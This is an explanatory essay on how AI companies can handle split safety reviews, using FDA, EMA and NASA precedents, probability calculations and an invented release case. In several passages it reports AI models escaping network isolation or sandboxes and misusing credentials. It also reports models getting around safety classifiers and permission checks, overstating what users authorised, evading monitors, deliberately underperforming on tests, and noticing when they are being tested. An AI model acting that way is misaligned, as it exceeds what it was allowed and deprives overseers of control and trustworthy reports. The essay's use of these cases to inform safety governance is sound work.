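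The withdrawal doesn't prove that Massie was right, because a drug can fail commercially and still work. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes how FDA reviewers defended the approval by citing data from two similar antibodies. Both antibodies later slowed patients' decline modestly in large trials. The agency's decision to rely on plaque looks better now than it did in 2021, but that is partly luck, since nobody had those trial results then, and the procedure was poor whether or not aducanumab works.

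### Eteplirsen

Five years earlier, the FDA had split over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mainly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted seven to six against the claim that would have supported accelerated approval. The agency's reviewers opposed approval too. Janet Woodcock, who directed the drug centre, decided to approve it anyway.

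Ellis Unger, the senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, filed a formal appeal. Because Woodcock headed the centre, the appeal went to an agency-wide board and then to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA approved the drug in September.

In some ways this was a better procedure than the one for aducanumab. Unger put his objection in writing, someone above Woodcock considered it, and the FDA published the dispute. But Califf left the scientific judgment to Woodcock, whose judgment Unger was challenging. An appeal of this kind can show whether officials followed the rules, and it makes them give reasons, but it offers less protection when they follow the rules and still reach the wrong decision.

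As a condition of approval, the manufacturer had to run another trial to confirm that the drug helps patients. More than eight years later, Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) listed that trial as delayed, so its result can't yet be used to settle the argument. If a condition takes effect only after release and has no firm deadline, the reviewers who objected may never get an answer.

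The health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three: these two drugs and Makena, which was meant to prevent premature birth. The inspector general's office wanted the FDA to define factors that would automatically send unusual cases to its accelerated approval council. An analyst from the office told Federal News Network that the agency had not agreed. Officials therefore still choose when to ask for the extra review, and they may be less inclined to ask the more they want to approve a drug.

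### How often the FDA departs from its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the agency was more restrictive. It disagreed with the committee more often when the committee was divided, which is sensible because an eight-to-seven vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

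Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to have found the opposite. They covered 2010 to 2021, and in most of their disagreements over new drugs the FDA was the more lenient side. The main explanation is how long each team waited before checking what the agency had done. Zhang and colleagues stopped after a year. Daval and colleagues reported results both after a year and as of November 2022:

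| Disagreements over new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 | 5 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 | 20 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 73% of their disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 80% of them, because many of its apparent refusals had only been delays and it had approved more of the drugs that its advisers opposed. The FDA typically took almost two years to approve a drug after a negative vote, so it may often have had new evidence.

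The FDA rarely asked the committee whether the new evidence was good enough. Only eight of the 325 meetings with a regulatory vote revisited a question that a committee had already voted on. In six of those, the committee supported a drug it had previously opposed. Reviewers evidently change their minds when they see better evidence, so the FDA missed a fairly easy check by not asking them again. Anthropic also skipped this check when it decided for itself that it had fixed the faults Apollo found in Claude Opus 4.

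Overall, the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that Daval and colleagues could compare. That doesn't show that the votes caused the decisions, because the committees may have predicted what the agency would have done anyway. The agency also chooses when to hold a meeting and what to ask. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A company could match the FDA's rate by consulting its advisers only when it expected to like their answer.

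### The European committee

In the European Union, a committee of experts from the member states prepares the European Medicines Agency's opinion on each new drug. One member, the rapporteur, leads the evaluation. For a new drug, a second member either critiques the rapporteur's report or writes a separate one. The committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, an approval needs votes from more than half of all members entitled to vote, with absent members counted in the total. Without that majority, the opinion is negative. The agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) sets out these rules.

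With 32 voting members, for example, a drug needs 17 votes for a positive opinion. If only 22 took part, a vote of 16 to 6 in its favour would still produce a negative opinion. Members without a conflict of interest must vote yes or no, even if they find the evidence inconclusive. The FDA's aducanumab committee could answer "uncertain", which gives a decision-maker more information but leaves open what to do.

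Members who disagree with the opinion must explain why in writing, and the agency publishes their reasons and names. After a narrow vote, outsiders can therefore see whether the dissenters shared one doubt or had several unrelated ones. But members who expect to be named may vote more cautiously, or vote to please the government that appointed them, even though the rules forbid governments from giving improper instructions.

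A company can ask the committee to re-examine its opinion. A different rapporteur then leads the new review, which can use only data that existed at the time of the first. The committee gave negative opinions on both eteplirsen and aducanumab. Whether either drug helps patients is still unsettled, so these opinions don't show that Europe was right and the FDA wrong. But under the European rules, no single official at the committee stage could have overruled the majority to approve either drug.

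### Challenger and Columbia

Before each space shuttle launch, NASA held a flight readiness review, at which managers certified that their parts of the mission were ready to fly. After the review for Challenger, the forecast for the launch site turned unusually cold. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

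NASA's booster managers challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, without giving the other engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

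The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of Thiokol's original advice. Thiokol had formally withdrawn its objection, so the record no longer showed a split. A simple way to avoid this is to send reviewers' written dissents up the chain of command with the decision package, as in an earlier drug-review manual, FDA (2004).

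Normally the engineers had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They had trouble doing so because they had not compared all the earlier flights, as the commission later did. Seals had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 0.3%.

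NASA had become less careful because it had been lucky. Shuttles with damaged seals had come back safely, and managers took this as a sign that they could tolerate the damage. The agency made much the same mistake with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had struck shuttles many times without causing a disaster, until a 1.67-pound piece made a hole in Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

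The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A shuttle manager who was behind schedule could then no longer waive a safety requirement.

### How NASA handles dissent now

NASA has a version of that authority for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the administrator, who heads the agency, delegates it to particular officials whose funding is independent of the projects they oversee. They are therefore independent of the project manager but not of the administrator.

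Anyone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests, and serious enough for higher management to review, can formally dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can go up level by level to the administrator. An older training document, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, excludes disagreements an engineer could live with. A dissenter needs a sound reason and must specifically ask for a decision. These limits keep dissents few enough for senior people to take each one seriously.

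A written right to dissent doesn't guarantee that people will use it. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* found that many employees across the US government considered dissent channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. It also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a dissent from those that resolve it. NASA's procedure resolves dissent, because someone has to make a decision and the dissenter can appeal it.

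### STS-121

The new arrangements faced a hard test in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's STS-121 flight. NASA had removed two large foam ramps from the fuel tank but kept smaller ones, which stopped ice forming around metal brackets. Engineers had tested a new design for these ice-frost ramps in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. The largest piece known to have come off in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds. Judging by computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible, and one could cause a catastrophe if it hit the worst place at the worst time.

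NASA classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from these ramps would probably destroy a shuttle over about 100 flights. Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor declared themselves "no-go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable.

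The administrator, Michael Griffin, had decided to launch. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that the launch certificate contained the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission", which both men crossed out. They wrote by hand that they were no-go because the shuttle might be lost, but would not appeal against the decision to fly.

The two notes are consistent because they concern different questions. In *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, Harwood (2006) quotes O'Connor's explanation that he saw an unacceptable risk of losing the vehicle, but not of losing the crew. If foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could shelter in the space station until a rescue flight arrived. Griffin accepted the risk to the vehicle because NASA needed to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010.

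O'Connor also said no partly to make sure that the decision went to Griffin, because managers of the shuttle programme could not themselves accept a risk in the "unacceptable" category. His objection was stronger than advice, since it took the decision away from those managers, but weaker than a veto, since Griffin could still launch. This arrangement is useful for a company that doesn't want to limit its safety reviewers to advice or give them a veto.

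Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but one safe flight is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 100 flights. The chance on any one flight would then be about 0.7%, so even if the engineers' estimate was correct, Discovery had more than a 99% chance of avoiding this kind of damage. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the chance of a disaster would have been about 11%.

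Griffin's decision deserves credit more for its procedure than for the safe landing. He heard the objections directly, everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why, and the objectors confirmed that they didn't think the crew was in unacceptable danger. None of this was true when Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger in 1986.

It had weaknesses too. Griffin had helped decide to keep the old ramps, so he was hearing an appeal against his own decision. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but because Griffin attended the first, NASA combined the two. This saved time but lost the benefit of a fresh look. The rescue shuttle would also have had the old ramps, and O'Connor admitted that launching it would have been a difficult decision if foam had crippled Discovery.

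### What could carry over to AI releases

An AI company resembles NASA more than it resembles the FDA, because NASA also judged a product it had paid for and wanted to use. The rule most worth copying is probably that a serious objection moves the decision to someone higher. It takes little time and doesn't let one reviewer block a release forever. In the invented case, the chief executive is already the decision-maker, so the alignment team's block would have to go to the board.

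Other features of these processes would also fit into a short schedule, and none requires better science. A company could pass every objection upward in the objector's own words, even if the objector's manager disagreed. It could treat the lack of a clear majority as a refusal when reviewers were judging the same severe danger. If it changed the standard for a release, as the FDA did with aducanumab, it could ask the reviewers to vote again.

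The FDA's longer appeals would be harder to copy, because ten weeks is more than twice the gap that OpenAI had planned between two of its Astra models. But companies set their own release schedules and can delay a release until an appeal is finished.

The weakness of the evidence is harder to fix. The FDA's reviewers had controlled trials and a legal standard to argue about, and NASA's engineers had wind tunnels and more than 100 earlier flights, yet they still disagreed. AI reviewers often have only tests that the model may recognise as tests, and thresholds that the company wrote itself. Someone hearing an appeal can check the first decision against an agreed standard if there is one, but otherwise the appeal mostly replaces one person's judgment with another's. AI companies should therefore expect appeals to expose bad reasoning more often than they settle what is true.

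A company can't gain a public regulator's independence by copying its procedures. FDA officials don't own shares in the companies whose drugs they approve, and the law requires them to hold advisory committee meetings in public. An AI company's executives gain from a launch and can stop publishing dissents when these become embarrassing. NASA administrator Michael Griffin also wanted to launch the shuttle, but he had no financial stake in it and answered to the president and Congress. A technical authority inside an AI company would need protected funding and direct access to the board, and would still work for the company whose product it judged.

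Griffin's reasons for launching also depended on a fallback for the crew, who could shelter on the space station. An AI company that keeps control of its model has a partial equivalent, because it can cut off access, but it should be careful about relying on this. The FDA took about four years to get Makena off the market after a large trial failed to show that it worked. Cutting off a model is much faster, but it won't help people whom the model has already harmed, many of whom may never have used it. If the company has published the weights, it can't cut off access for people who have downloaded them.

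## Resolving a split outcome, step by step

When reviewers split, the final decision-maker can estimate how likely the danger is, but only by knowing who looked for it. Suppose 1 model in 10 has a certain danger, and a reviewer who looks for it has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Three reviewers look for it independently. One blocks the model and the other two approve it. A dangerous model would get these verdicts with a chance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and a safe one with a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Since safe models are nine times as common, the chance that this one is dangerous is

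$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.032}{0.1 \times 0.032 + 0.9 \times 0.081} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2%. Despite the block, the model looks safer than it did before anyone reviewed it.

Now suppose only the blocking reviewer examined that danger, and the other two approved the model after looking for something else. Their approvals don't bear on it, so the calculation uses the block alone:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

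The summary "two approvals, one block" would be accurate in both cases, but the danger is about eleven times as likely in the second.

### The cost of a wrong release and a wrong delay

Whether 4.2% is too high depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the chance of danger, delay is the better choice when

$$\frac{\text{cost of releasing a dangerous model}}{\text{cost of delaying a safe one}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

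At 4.2%, delay is better once the harm exceeds about 23 times the loss from delaying, while at 47% the harm only has to be slightly greater than that loss.

| Verdicts | Chance of danger | Delay is better if the harm exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 0.1% | 820 |
| Two approvals and one block | 4.2% | 23 |
| The same, but both approvals rest on one set of test runs | 16% | 5 |
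| One block, and nobody else looked | 47% | 1.1 |
| One approval and two blocks | 61% | 0.6 |

The third row treats the two approvals as a single approval, because someone who reads a colleague's test results adds little to them.

The 10% starting estimate is the least certain number in the calculation. If only 1 model in 100 had the danger, the 4.2% would fall to 0.4% and the 47% to 7.5%. Two executives with different starting estimates could reach opposite decisions from the same verdicts, so they should write their estimates down before the verdicts arrive.

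The formula also assumes that the delay prevents the harm, which it won't if the company then releases the same model on the same evidence. If the delay has only a 50% chance of leading to a fix, the factor of 23 doubles to about 46.

Delay can harm both the developer and the public. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got around its network isolation, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says the model roughly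 doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. Delaying such a model's release leaves those flaws unfixed for longer.

The company bears much of the loss from a delay, but most of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company. An executive who estimates only the company's losses will set the ratio of harm from a bad release to loss from a delay far too low.

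### The order of the steps

Some steps can make later ones unnecessary, so the order matters:

1. Confirm that all the reviewers tested the same snapshot.
2. Classify the disagreement as one of fact, standard, scope or acceptable risk.
3. Run the test that would separate the views.
4. Choose between repair, restricted release, delay and refusal.
5. Send whatever remains in dispute to a named decision-maker.
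6. Record the dissent and the reply to it.
7. Set the events that will reopen the decision.

Checking the snapshot takes about an hour and sometimes ends the dispute. The check has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states which configuration each section tested. In one test of political influence campaigns, a "helpful-only" variant, without safeguards, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test measured persuasion of simulated people. A reviewer who had tested the public version might have found much less, and both results could have been correct because the configurations differed.

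### Four kinds of disagreement

| Kind | What the reviewers disagree about | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What the model does, or whether a safeguard works | A test |
| Standard | What a phrase such as "meaningful help" requires | A ruling from whoever owns the policy, which then applies to later models too |
| Scope | Nothing, because they examined different dangers or uses | Nothing needs settling, and every objection stands |
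| Acceptable risk | Whether a risk they both estimate at 0.3% is low enough | The final decision-maker's judgment |

A quick way to classify a dispute is to ask each reviewer whether they would change their verdict if the other's findings were correct. If they would, the dispute is about fact. If they wouldn't, further testing will probably waste time, as it would have in the Fable 5 suspension, where the two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak had to be.

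Disputes about standards and acceptable risk are the easiest to settle dishonestly, because someone can change the criteria to suit the model under review. In the usual sequence that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, long before it evaluates any particular risk. A company that has to interpret its standard during a dispute can at least check how the new interpretation would have applied to its last few models.

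### Running the test that separates the views

A test is useful if the reviewers predict different results, and they should write down their predictions before running it. OpenAI built such a test after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Someone who believed that any sufficiently capable model would cheat on such tasks would have expected Astra to try too.

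The company can work out before running the new test how much each result should change its decision. Suppose the test detects the danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After one block and two approvals on the same question, the chance of danger is 4.2%. A clean result would lower it to about 0.5%, and a bad one would raise it to 44%. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the company should delay before the test but release after a clean result. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, even a clean result doesn't justify release, so the company needs a stronger test or a different remedy.

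The same clean result is much less reassuring when only the blocking reviewer had looked for the danger. It lowers the chance from 47% to about 9%, which is still twice as high as the chance in the other case before the test.

### Repair, delay and refusal

Repair is the best remedy if it works, but it produces a new snapshot, so the other reviewers may have to repeat some of their tests. Anthropic's tests of its recent models show how a company can measure a repair's effect. Anthropic ran each model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected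 they were being tested, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement is probably genuine in part, but these figures don't show how much of it is.

Delay makes sense when the company expects to learn something by a particular date. The company can hold back only the functions the objection concerns and release the rest. Similarly, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its research models' work wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

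Refusal means the company will not release this snapshot at all. It is the right choice when the harm would be severe and nobody can name a repair, a restriction or a test that would change the reviewer's verdict. The company can still build a different version, so refusing a snapshot is a much smaller loss than abandoning a model. Executives who confuse the two will resist refusal more than they should.

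### Restricted and staged release

A company can restrict who uses a model, what it can do for them, or both. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification, tiers of access, staged deployment and limits on a model's permissions among the usual methods. These restrictions are particularly useful when reviewers disagree, because a reviewer often objects to only some uses of a model.

OpenAI used this remedy for GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. The public can use the model, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to offer those features next through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

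The arrangement depends on the barrier between the two groups. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber tasks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers add another barrier. If they caught 95% of such requests and failed independently of the model, about 0.4% of attempts would succeed. But a jailbreak that gets past the model may well get past the classifiers too, so developers test safeguards both separately and together.

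Restricting access can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt their work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company also has a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards, since Fortune (2026) reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's announcement gives the order in which access would widen but not the evidence that would justify each stage. Without requirements for that evidence, a staged release can become a full release through small steps that nobody reviews.

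Anthropic divides access in a similar way between Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations. Fable 5 passed certain requests for help with cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Every enterprise customer can also benefit from Mythos through Claude Security, but can't ask it for an attack, because the product only scans code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review.

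Anthropic has widened access to its models gradually. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the first Mythos went to selected government agencies, banks and software providers in April 2026, and Fable reached the wider market two months later. By November the company was offering Mythos to more firms in the United States and abroad.

The public version has become less restrictive too. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. These can both be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, but more lenient classifiers would also block fewer requests. A cyber reviewer asked to approve the change should therefore check how many known attacks get through.

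A company can replace one disputed release decision with two easier ones by offering two versions of the model. A cyber reviewer might approve Fable for everyone and Mythos only for vetted customers. An alignment reviewer who found that the underlying model deceives its users would object to both versions, because both use that model.

### When restriction doesn't answer the objection

Restricting which customers can use a model protects against dangers posed by customers. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions, and points out that Astra could take such actions during internal development as well as after release. Limiting access to trustworthy customers or keeping the model inside the company therefore offers little protection against unauthorised actions by Astra.

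Internal use may even be more dangerous. According to OpenAI, as reported by IT之家, employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks switched off. According to the system card, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each of them the model was trying to finish its user's task. That low rate could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs.

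OpenAI's safety overview describes a new alignment evaluation that Astra-class models must pass before employees may use them. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to, and could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Monitoring is therefore a weaker answer to an alignment objection than it would have been for an earlier model, even though Astra otherwise behaved better than its predecessor.

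### The decision, the dissent and the reply

Any disagreement that remains after the remedy should go to one person or body, named before the dispute began. Only someone senior to the person who first proposed the release should be able to overrule a serious objection, as in NASA's formal dissent process. The decision-maker needs the objection itself, the estimated chance of danger, the likely harms of releasing the model and of withholding it, and the company's reasons for rejecting other remedies.

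A reply to a dissent should answer the specific request. In October 2026, OpenAI publicly denied that it had dismissed three researchers for raising safety concerns. *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* (reporter.gr) reports that the three had written to the board and safety committees, asking the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the principle of keeping models open to monitoring and was investing heavily in it. As reported, OpenAI didn't say whether it would suspend anything. A better reply would have accepted or refused the request and given the reason, so that someone could later check whether it was sound.

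The company should then list the events that would reopen the decision, who watches for them, and what happens when one occurs. In 2025 OpenAI promised to reassess its safeguards "if new evidence emerges", which leaves someone to decide each time whether the evidence is new enough. A numerical threshold is harder to dispute. For example, the company might agree to suspend access and then hold a new review if it confirms more than three serious incidents in the first 10,000 tasks. For the most severe dangers, one incident should be enough to trigger both steps.

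### The invented case resolved

In the invented case, the biology team approved the model, the cyber team approved it for vetted customers, the alignment team blocked it, and the outside evaluator reached no conclusion. The three internal teams tested the third release candidate. The outside evaluator had tested an earlier one, so the company sets that result aside until the evaluator tests the current one.

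The next step removes most of the apparent conflict. The biology and cyber approvals don't weaken the alignment team's block, because the block concerns authorisation, which is a different danger. The outside evaluator asked the same question as the alignment team, but only the team has usable evidence. That leaves only the alignment team's objection, and nothing in the other reviews rebuts it.

The chief executive does not need the 47% figure either, because the alignment team has seen the model use credentials without permission. It did so in 9 of 400 runs, so the true rate in such tests is probably between 1% and 4%. The remaining factual question is whether live monitoring, which the team had switched off, would stop the model in time.

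The company therefore runs 1,000 new tests with monitoring on and asks the outside evaluator to test the same candidate in environments of its own design. Suppose the model tries to use other people's credentials in 24 of the 1,000 runs, and monitoring stops 20 of them. The outside evaluator sees the behaviour in 5 of 200 runs. The two reviewers now agree about the behaviour, and monitoring is a partial remedy. If customers gave the model 50,000 similar tasks a week, about 200 unauthorised uses would get through each week.

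The chief executive first suggests selling the model to vetted customers next week. This would meet the cyber team's condition but not resolve the alignment team's objection, because the model misused credentials with no attacker involved. Vetted customers may also have more valuable systems at risk.

Restricting the model's tools would resolve the split. The company offers vetted customers a version that writes code but can't log in to anything, once the alignment team has tested and approved it. The company's own engineers get the same version, and the full agent runs only in sealed tests with fake credentials while the company retrains it. The chief executive can make this decision alone because it doesn't overrule anyone.

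The company had never settled whether the alignment team could veto a release. It can settle this now, before anyone has results for the next candidate. The board decides that only it may overrule the team's veto, and that it must give written reasons.

The fourth candidate makes no unauthorised use of credentials in 1,000 runs without monitoring, the result the alignment team had asked for. The outside evaluator finds none in 300 runs of its own. The biology and cyber teams repeat their decisive tests because of the retraining. The cyber team finds that the model refuses slightly fewer dangerous requests than before but that the classifiers still work, and it keeps its condition that the model be released only to vetted customers. All four reviewers approve a release to those customers.

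One member of the alignment team dissents. The fourth candidate suspects more often than the third that it is being tested, so it may have learned to behave well only in tests. More tests of the same kind cannot refute this. In a written reply, the chief executive accepts that the doubt is reasonable and limits the first stage to 20 customers who know about the earlier fault and agree to continuous monitoring. More than three confirmed unauthorised uses in the first 10,000 tasks will suspend access automatically.

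If the fault still occurred at its old rate of 2.25%, the model would make about 225 attempts in those 10,000 tasks, and monitoring that detected only one in ten would still record more than enough to suspend access. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the model would exceed the limit by chance only about 2% of the time. The company releases the agent on these terms and will review the results before adding more customers.

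### Signs of a bad process

Conditions that nobody checks are probably the most common sign, because adding a condition satisfies everyone in the meeting. If a release depends on vetting customers, someone should be able to report how many applicants the company has turned away. The strongest conditions stop the work when they aren't met. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI can use to halt research jobs. Every research job that runs a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and if the system itself goes down, it refuses all requests. The linking requirement guarantees that a safety case exists, but not that it is a good one.

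It can be hard for outsiders to tell that a model was reviewed repeatedly until someone approved it, because the file may contain only the final verdict. With the error rates used above, someone who sees only one approval would estimate a 2.4% chance that the snapshot is dangerous. If two earlier reviewers had blocked the same snapshot, the correct estimate would be 61%. Seeking a second opinion is reasonable as long as the first one stays in the file.

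Treating a missed review deadline as approval is a similar mistake. An approval lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%, but a reviewer who hasn't finished has provided no evidence, so the chance is still 10%. The company should record the review as inconclusive. If it releases the model anyway, someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

Reasons written after the decision can't have influenced it. Readers can often detect this from the dates on the documents, or from a justification that cites tests the company finished after the launch. OpenAI recommends writing the safety documents before a training run, and the same order makes sense for a release. Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they're honest, since an executive may already have decided privately, but it gives objectors something to answer while the decision can still change.

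A file with no blocks is also suspicious. With three reviewers and the false-alarm rate used above, ten safe models would all pass without a block only about 4% of the time. Better reviewers would raise fewer false alarms, so a clean record doesn't prove that objections were suppressed. An investigator who finds one should still ask the reviewers whether they ever objected in conversation and were persuaded not to write it down.
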